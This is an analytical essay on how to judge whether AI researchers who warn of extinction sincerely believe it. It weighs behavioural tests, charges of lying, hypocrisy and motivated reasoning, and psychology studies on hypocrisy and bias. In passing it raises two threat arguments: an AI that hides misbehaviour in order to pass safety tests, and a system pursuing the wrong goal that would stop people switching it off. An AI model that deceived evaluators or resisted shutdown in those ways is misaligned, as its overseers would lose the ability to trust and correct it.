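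Wennerberg suggests an answer on the researchers' behalf. He says they do think the risk is serious, and that to them, taking it seriously means staying calm and studying the problem abstractly and with discipline. He understands this but finds it very strange. He says he would be out of his mind if he believed there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year. He contrasts the researchers with the protest group Stop AI, whose members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates and lived in homeless shelters so they could devote themselves to the cause. He thinks people might call them mad, but nobody would accuse them of not believing in the risk.

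He is probably right about how this sounds to most people, but neither person he discusses gave the forecast that he says would drive him mad. Hubinger's figure, spread evenly over ten years, is a little over 1% a year, and Shlegeris's 20% includes wars and other disasters that most people would survive. Both numbers are still frightening, but people do keep working while facing a 1% annual risk of death.

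Panic also fades with years of familiarity. Someone who was terrified of AI in 2015 couldn't have stayed terrified for eleven years and still done useful work. Surgeons and air traffic controllers speak calmly about things that could kill people, partly because panic would make them worse at preventing it. Some of the calm is deliberate, if Coxon is right about how senior people talk to the press.

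Tone is also a bad test because someone pretending to hold the belief to attract attention would have good reason to sound frightened. A trembling voice is easy to fake, and audiences evidently expect one. Flat, technical language is at least as likely to come from a sincere researcher who has spent years among other researchers as from a fraud.

Wennerberg also suspects that the researchers take some pleasure in the apocalypse, with its glory and its battle against the machines, and deny it. Perhaps some do enjoy it, but people can enjoy the drama of a danger and still really believe in it.

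### Which tests tell a listener most

A test is informative if sincere and insincere people would act very differently. By that standard, giving up a lot of money or years of one's life is the best of these tests. Few people would take a two-thirds cut to a $200,000 salary to support a story they thought was false, though some might do it for interesting work or the respect of their friends. Someone who didn't believe in the risk would similarly have little reason to stand outside an office for a month.

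Stopping pension contributions is the next strongest evidence of belief, because a believer loses little by it while someone pretending would risk a poor old age. It is more persuasive when people explain what they expect, as Soares has, since others stop for reasons such as wanting cash available. Buying the puts Cowen suggests would be weaker evidence, because plenty of investors insure themselves against crashes that have nothing to do with AI.

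Having children is weaker evidence than both, because the desire for a child is strong and varies a lot from person to person. A $100 bet is weaker still, and tone of voice is almost no evidence. The bombing test is the weakest, because if one sincere believer in ten thousand would attack a data centre, and no insincere person would, a listener learns practically nothing from the fact that someone hasn't.

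Critics usually cite things that people haven't done, which are much weaker evidence about sincerity than the acts would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of sincere people would stop saving for retirement, compared with 2% of insincere people. A listener who starts out 70% confident that a speaker is sincere should become 96% confident if the speaker has stopped saving. If the speaker still saves, the listener's confidence should fall only to 66%, because most sincere people save too. Soares's lack of retirement savings is therefore fairly strong evidence that he means what he says, while Yampolskiy's savings are only slight evidence that he doesn't.

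## Charges of insincerity and motivated reasoning

When critics can't tell from people's conduct whether they really fear AI, they often ask what those people gain by saying so. On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the newsletter Spitfire News published *I don't believe AI will kill us all* by the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026). In the essay, whose subtitle refers to a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", Tenbarge sets out to explain who benefits from frightening the public. Step 4 of the children argument similarly draws a conclusion about how large the danger is from people's reasons for warning about it.

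### Four different accusations

"They don't really mean it" can stand for at least four accusations, and each needs its own evidence.

*Lying* is saying what one thinks is false. To prove it, a critic would need evidence that the speaker privately thinks AI is fairly safe, such as an internal email or a remark to a friend. The little that Coxon and Samuel Marks have revealed about their senior colleagues suggests the opposite.

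*Hypocrisy* is breaking a standard that one holds other people to, so a critic has to point to both the standard and the breach. A mother who says that AI may kill everyone hasn't told anyone else to stay childless, so she breaks no rule of her own by having a baby. The charge fits some founders and funders of AI companies better. The philosopher Émile Torres compares such people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. In Salon, Torres wrote that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, called human-level AI "by far the biggest risk" of the century, although he had invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Elon Musk comes closer still to hypocrisy, because he signed a letter in early 2023 asking all AI labs to pause their most advanced training for six months, then announced a lab of his own four months later.

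*Motivated reasoning* is reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, while believing that one is following the evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of arriving at a particular answer. *Of Headlamps and Marbles*, a paper on how people judge fairness, quotes a broad definition of *motive* that covers "any wish, desire, or preference" about how the reasoning turns out. On Kunda's account, as *Cognitive bias and attitude distortion of a priority decision* summarises it, people draw the conclusion they want only if they can find persuasive evidence for it, so a motivated reasoner usually has arguments and believes them.

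To support this charge, a critic has to show that the speaker treats evidence differently depending on which conclusion it favors. The same paper describes an experiment by the political scientist David Redlawsk, in which people who reported reasoning this way increased their support for a candidate they liked after learning something bad about him or her. Similarly, an AI researcher might grow more worried whether a system fails a safety test or passes it, assuming that a system that passes must be hiding something. That suspicion can be reasonable if the system is clever enough to cheat. But a researcher who can't name any result that would lower their p(doom) probably isn't following the evidence.

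The fourth charge is that people hold the belief to *belong*. Their friends and colleagues think AI will kill everyone, and disagreeing would be lonely. A critic could support this by showing that people's forecasts change when their group's leaders change theirs, or that people who leave the group drop the belief without meeting a new argument. Van Leeuwen's theory of religious credence is a detailed version of the idea. But people can also pick up true beliefs this way. For example, most people believe in germs because everyone around them does.

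Of the four, only lying requires the speaker to privately think the danger is smaller than they say, so a person guilty of any of the others can be sincere.

### Panic, profit and importance

Tenbarge calls predictions of apocalypse a "tried-and-true" way for the AI industry to build hype and influence regulation. She also reports that anxious readers sent her many messages after she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon. Some couldn't see what anyone would gain by saying that their own industry was working toward human extinction.

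Those readers had a point, because if such talk reliably attracted money, the heads of all the big technology companies should be using it, and most of them have done the reverse. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the fear of an AI overlord was overhyped. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but by November 2023, when OpenAI was far bigger, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His statements fit several explanations. He may have changed his mind, or investors and regulators may have made it riskier for him to speak frankly. A cynic can also say that fear helped him recruit staff and raise money when OpenAI was small, and that he stopped appealing to it once he no longer needed it.

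The profit story fits Coxon poorly. He quit and accused his employers of gambling with people's lives, which would be odd behavior for someone recruited to a billionaires' campaign, even if some billionaires benefit from what he says. Tenbarge notes that he had reportedly been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. That is a fair reason to ask how much he saw there, though he had worked at OpenAI before.

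A month later, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer made a more personal accusation in a Fortune commentary, *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026). He says that people with "something to sell" are telling the story, and that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important. This is closer to a charge of motivated reasoning than of lying. As evidence, he says that the same people warned from about 2013 that AI would take everyone's job, then switched to extinction "somewhere in late 2023" when the jobs didn't disappear.

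Messer's dates are wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called human-level AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, and Anna Salamon was recruiting people to work on the danger in about 2008. Altman's warning came eight years before the supposed switch. Messer also cites a lot of employment data, including an American unemployment rate of 4.3% to 4.5% through 2025 and most of 2026. These data are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but they have no bearing on whether people could lose control of a much more capable system. Messer also co-founded a technology company, so readers who dismiss speakers for having something to sell would have to dismiss him too.

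### A recurring taste for apocalypse

Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more careful argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium magazine on 22 April 2026. He doesn't accuse anyone of making money. He argues that demand for stories in which technology destroys civilisation far exceeds the supply of such events. After the First World War, writers and politicians expected ever more powerful weapons to wipe out civilisation. Later generations feared worldwide radiation from cobalt bombs, mass starvation in the 1970s, exhausted mines, nuclear winter and an uninhabitably hot planet, and now many people fear AI.

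Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way each time. Intellectuals argue, usually with sound logic, that something would end civilisation if it went far enough. Then some of them, on much weaker grounds, describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. He says the unjustified step is always from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and that some experts take it partly because of ideology and psychological pressure.

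Landau-Taylor may be right that people have an appetite for such stories, but the pattern would look much the same if technology kept producing new dangers and people kept noticing them. He accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918, and says that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits. A count of past extinction prophecies can also include only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. But people would have survived the predicted famines and drowned cities to write about them, so those failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates.

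Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over technology, makes a similar comparison between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation. It cites Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Most of those children won't start kindergarten until about 2028, so it is too early to say the prediction has failed. It may never fail, because "a fair chance" is vague enough to be consistent with all of them reaching kindergarten.

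Landau-Taylor's essay also conflicts with the children argument. He lists forgoing children and giving up on retirement savings among the things that believers in an apocalypse might do. He thinks the prophecy is probably false, but he assumes that many people sincerely believe it. A critic can't accuse the same worried researcher both of being too eager to believe in doom and of not believing in it.

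### Accusations from the worried

People who fear AI also question others' motives. One forum commenter claimed that a significant minority of AI researchers would welcome human extinction if AI flourished afterwards, and that they care about their digital creations but not their biological descendants. A few people do hold views like this. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist", and Karen Hao has described others with similar views. But the commenter gave no evidence that a significant minority of researchers hold them, and most AI researchers work on problems unrelated to replacing humanity.

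Torres has made a related accusation against people who warn about AI. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, responded that when leading figures in AI talk about extinction, they aren't really concerned with the fate of actual humans. On this view, the signatories may sincerely fear something other than the deaths of the people reading the statement. To show that about a particular signatory, a critic would need to know what future that person would accept, for instance whether they would be content if machines carried on without us. Having children counts in a speaker's favour here, since most parents care about at least a few human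 descendants.

People sometimes also say that the childless have no stake in the future, an accusation more familiar from politics than from AI. In 2021 JD Vance, then running for the Senate, complained that the United States was run by people without children who had no direct stake in it. Someone could say the same of a childless executive who takes risks with superintelligence. But childless people have friends, students and nephews, and if the danger is only ten years away, their own lives are at risk too.

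Parents face the opposite suspicion, that they play down a danger they couldn't bear to think about. Investors in AI companies are also suspected of playing it down, because they stand to lose money if governments take the warnings seriously. Either suspicion may be right about particular people. But Molly Kinder and Liz Black, the two mothers in the CNN report, became more frightened of AI because they had children. Wanting a child to be safe can make a parent avoid thinking about a threat or think about it constantly, so knowing that someone is a parent doesn't tell us which way they are biased.

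### A fact that counts against everyone

Between them, these accusations cover every possible speaker.

| | Warns of extinction | Says the risk is small |
|---|---|---|
| Has children | Can't mean it | Can't bear to face it |
| Has no children | Has given up on life | Has no stake in the future |

The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* is an example of the bottom left box. It makes fun of people with a high p(doom) who "seem otherwise intelligent" and yet argue that there is no point in having children. Its writer doesn't necessarily also think that worried parents are frauds, and different critics may fill each box. But an audience that hears all these criticisms will learn that no family size can count in a speaker's favour.

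A listener can guard against this by deciding what each answer would mean before asking whether the speaker has children. If having a child would count against the speaker's sincerity, having none must count in its favour. A listener who would lose confidence either way was not that confident to begin with and was only looking for an excuse to doubt.

A fair test of step 1 is harder to design because critics and believers disagree about which parents are sincere. Researchers could identify sincere people by something unrelated to children. They could take everyone who gave up a large sum over AI safety, as Kokotajlo did, or took a big pay cut, and compare how often they later had children with how often unworried colleagues of the same age and income did. Before looking at the data, the researchers would have to state how large a sacrifice counts, how high a p(doom) counts and over what period,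 and how big a gap in births would support step 1. If both groups had children about equally often, the critic would have to give up step 1 or argue that people make large financial sacrifices for a belief they don't hold.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

Psychologists have a partial explanation for why the charge of hypocrisy is popular even where it doesn't fit. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose that people who condemn a misdeed imply that they don't commit it themselves. Someone who complains about people who waste energy, for example, seems to be saying that they don't waste it. In the first of four studies, people took condemnation as a sign that the speaker was good, and in the second they found it more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. In the third, they judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their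 own conduct.

The fourth study looked at "honest hypocrites", who condemn something and admit that they do it themselves. People judged them less harshly for confessing, which they shouldn't have done if they mainly disliked inconsistency or weak will. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that people thought honest hypocrites no worse than those who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* says that in one of the studies, 619 participants each read four scenarios online. Paul Bloom, the psychologist who asked a gloomy professor about his retirement savings, was one of the researchers.

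On this theory, worried parents aren't hypocrites, because nobody who hears them warn that AI may kill everyone thinks they are claiming credit for being childless. The theory applies more naturally to AI companies. A firm that talks gravely about safety seems to be claiming that its own work is safe, and people will resent the firm if that turns out to be false. Evan Hubinger came closer to honest hypocrisy when he admitted that Anthropic was building the technology without a plan for aligning superintelligence. But the studies measured how harshly people judged someone's character, not whether they believed a frightening claim.

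Candour can also make people think less of the speaker. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers who studied people's stated views on dishonesty reported that admitting to moral nuance was judged even more harshly than hypocrisy. If the same is true of views on AI risk, a father who says "I think there's a one in five chance that this kills my daughter, and I'd have her again" may win less respect than someone with a simple rule, however honest he is.

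Some listeners may look for hypocrisy because they dislike the message. Pillow, Hale and colleagues (2023), in *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, suggest that people accuse a speaker of hypocrisy when they feel threatened, which lets them dismiss what the speaker said. They asked students to describe a time when someone had acted like a hypocrite and, as they expected, found threats to things like self-esteem, trust and control in the 201 stories they coded. In a second study, of 237 people, those who felt more threatened by someone also saw more hypocrisy in that person and were more likely to reject the person's advice.

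A warning that your children may die is very threatening, so this would explain many of the charges of insincerity. But both studies relied on people's reports of encounters in their own lives, and neither can show whether the feeling of threat came before the judgment of hypocrisy. Perhaps people felt threatened because the other person was a hypocrite. The students' stories also seem to have involved people who had wronged them or others, whereas an AI researcher on television hasn't betrayed anyone's trust.

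### The climate scientist's heating bill

Climate researchers were being judged by their own conduct well before Coxon resigned. According to Grist, while Shahzeen Attari was giving a conference talk about energy use, someone in the audience asked her, "Did you fly here?" Attari decided to study what difference the answer makes.

In 2016 she and two colleagues reported two large online surveys in which people read about a climate researcher who advises others to use less energy. Participants said they were more likely to follow the advice if the researcher's own carbon footprint was small (Indiana University, *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible*, 2016).

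The same team repeated the test with a larger sample of 3,646 Americans in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019). Participants read about a distinguished researcher who recommends saving energy and argues for one public policy, such as a carbon tax. In the question period, someone asks how much energy he uses at home. Half of the participants learned that he has a modest house and a low bill, and the other half that he has a large house, a high bill and no efficient appliances. On a scale from −1 to +1, his credibility averaged 0.51 with the low bill and 0.07 with the high one. The averages in the 2016 test were 0.55 and zero.

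That is a big drop, but part of it was inevitable because two of the six questions in the credibility score are about whether the man's behaviour matches his advice and whether he has good reasons for that behaviour. Support for his policy is a better guide to whether people discount a conclusion because of the speaker's conduct, and it fell much less, by about 0.2 on a five-point scale for most policies. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

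In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, a researcher who had reduced his high home energy use regained most of his credibility. Small changes, such as new light bulbs and a lower thermostat, worked about as well as moving to a smaller house with solar panels. The participants in both experiments were paid volunteers reacting to short invented stories, so nobody knows how long the effects last or whether any participants changed their own energy use.

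Audiences also misjudge which conduct matters. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* reports that people cared more about the researcher's energy use at home than about his flights, even though flying makes up much more of a researcher's footprint. Listeners who focus on a speaker's children and overlook the speaker's job at an AI company may be making a similar mistake.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. The climate researcher was telling people to do something he hadn't done himself, and parents who worry about AI mostly aren't doing that. He could also win back his audience by changing his light bulbs, whereas parents can't undo having had a child and wouldn't want to.

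### Attacks on a scientist's motives

Other experiments test the effect of accusing a scientist of standing to profit. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave people a series of scientific claims attributed to named researchers, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Half of the claims under study came with a damaging sentence about either the research or the researcher. People rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the table shows how far their ratings fell.

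| What people learned | 439 students | 199 adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher faked data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher faked data for an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Colleagues think the researcher is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The researcher's degree is from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |

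The first four rows don't differ reliably from one another in either experiment, and the last two don't differ reliably from zero. A hint that a company was paying the scientist did as much damage as a flaw in the study, while a reputation for sloppiness did almost none. This may be why critics of AI warnings more often accuse the speakers of selling something than of being bad at their jobs.

These people weren't necessarily being irrational. Barnes and colleagues chose invented or unfamiliar claims, so readers had little besides the scientist's word to judge them by, and it makes sense to trust a paid consultant less. It is odder that the flaw lowered ratings by only about half a point, since a study of foot powder and cancer with no control group is hardly evidence at all.

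Speakers can also lose trust by disclosing their values. *Values in environmental research* reports two experiments in which scientists who acknowledged their values sometimes seemed less credible. The effect depended partly on whether listeners shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion was consistent with them. A researcher who begins a talk with "speaking as a father" might therefore win over some of the audience and lose others.

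These experiments were all about everyday hypocrisy, medicine, energy or the environment. None were about AI researchers, whose claims are stranger and more frightening than claims about a product such as foot powder.

### Other people's biases

Both sides in the AI dispute can easily describe each other's motives. People are generally better at this than at noticing their own motives, a pattern that the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues named the *bias blind spot*. Later research has found it repeatedly. In three large studies, Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, asked people how much existing beliefs and social stigmas would influence them and how much these would influence others. People of all backgrounds expected more bias from others. Elashi and Mills (2015), in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, found the pattern already present in 88 children aged seven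 to ten, who thought they were less likely than another child to make biased judgements.

Wang and Jeon found the gap especially wide among people who strongly believed that biases exist. That ought to worry the rationalist community, which talks about bias constantly, and critics who specialise in exposing other people's motives. In their third study, the gap faded when people predicted their own reactions and other people's at the same time. So a critic could write down what they would like to be true about AI, and what they would lose if they were wrong, before writing that doomsayers need to feel important or that optimists can't face the truth.

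### From motives to the size of the risk

Even if a speaker's motive is proven, it may be very weak evidence about AI. Its strength as evidence depends on whether the speaker is asking for trust or offering an argument.

A speaker's motives matter a good deal when a listener can't check the claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and that an impartial expert would give a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. After hearing a warning from an expert who seems impartial, the listener should raise the estimate to 50%. If the listener then learns that this expert makes a living from frightening people and would have given the warning 80% of the time either way, the warning is no longer evidence of danger, and the estimate should return to 20%.

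But the listener in step 4 is wrong to go *below* 20%, because a warning that the expert would have given in any case isn't evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous.

Of these charges, only lying would be a reason to worry less about AI, because it would mean that an expert privately thinks the risk is low. It is also the charge with the least evidence. Motivated reasoning and a wish to belong are more plausible, but they only give a listener reason to discount the warning.

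An argument that people can inspect is different, because they can test it whoever offers it. Landau-Taylor, for example, says that most nuclear winter models came from activist scientists who openly wanted to frighten world leaders. On its own, this would only be a reason to check their work carefully. But he also says that smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere much faster than the models implied. If he is right, the models are doubtful whatever motives the scientists had.

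Most warnings about AI combine argument with testimony. Anyone can examine the argument that a system pursuing the wrong goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is nearly all testimony, because he gave no calculation that an outsider could follow. It is fair to consider his motives when deciding how much weight to give that number, but doing so is much less useful for assessing the argument. Even there, a motivated speaker may leave out inconvenient evidence, which listeners then can't examine.

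Outsiders who have to rely on testimony can at least check whether people with different interests agree. Coxon gave up his job, Hubinger kept his, and David Krueger works at a university, and all three say that AI might kill everyone. Money can't easily explain their agreement. A shared circle of friends and reading might explain it better, so agreement from researchers outside that circle would be stronger evidence.
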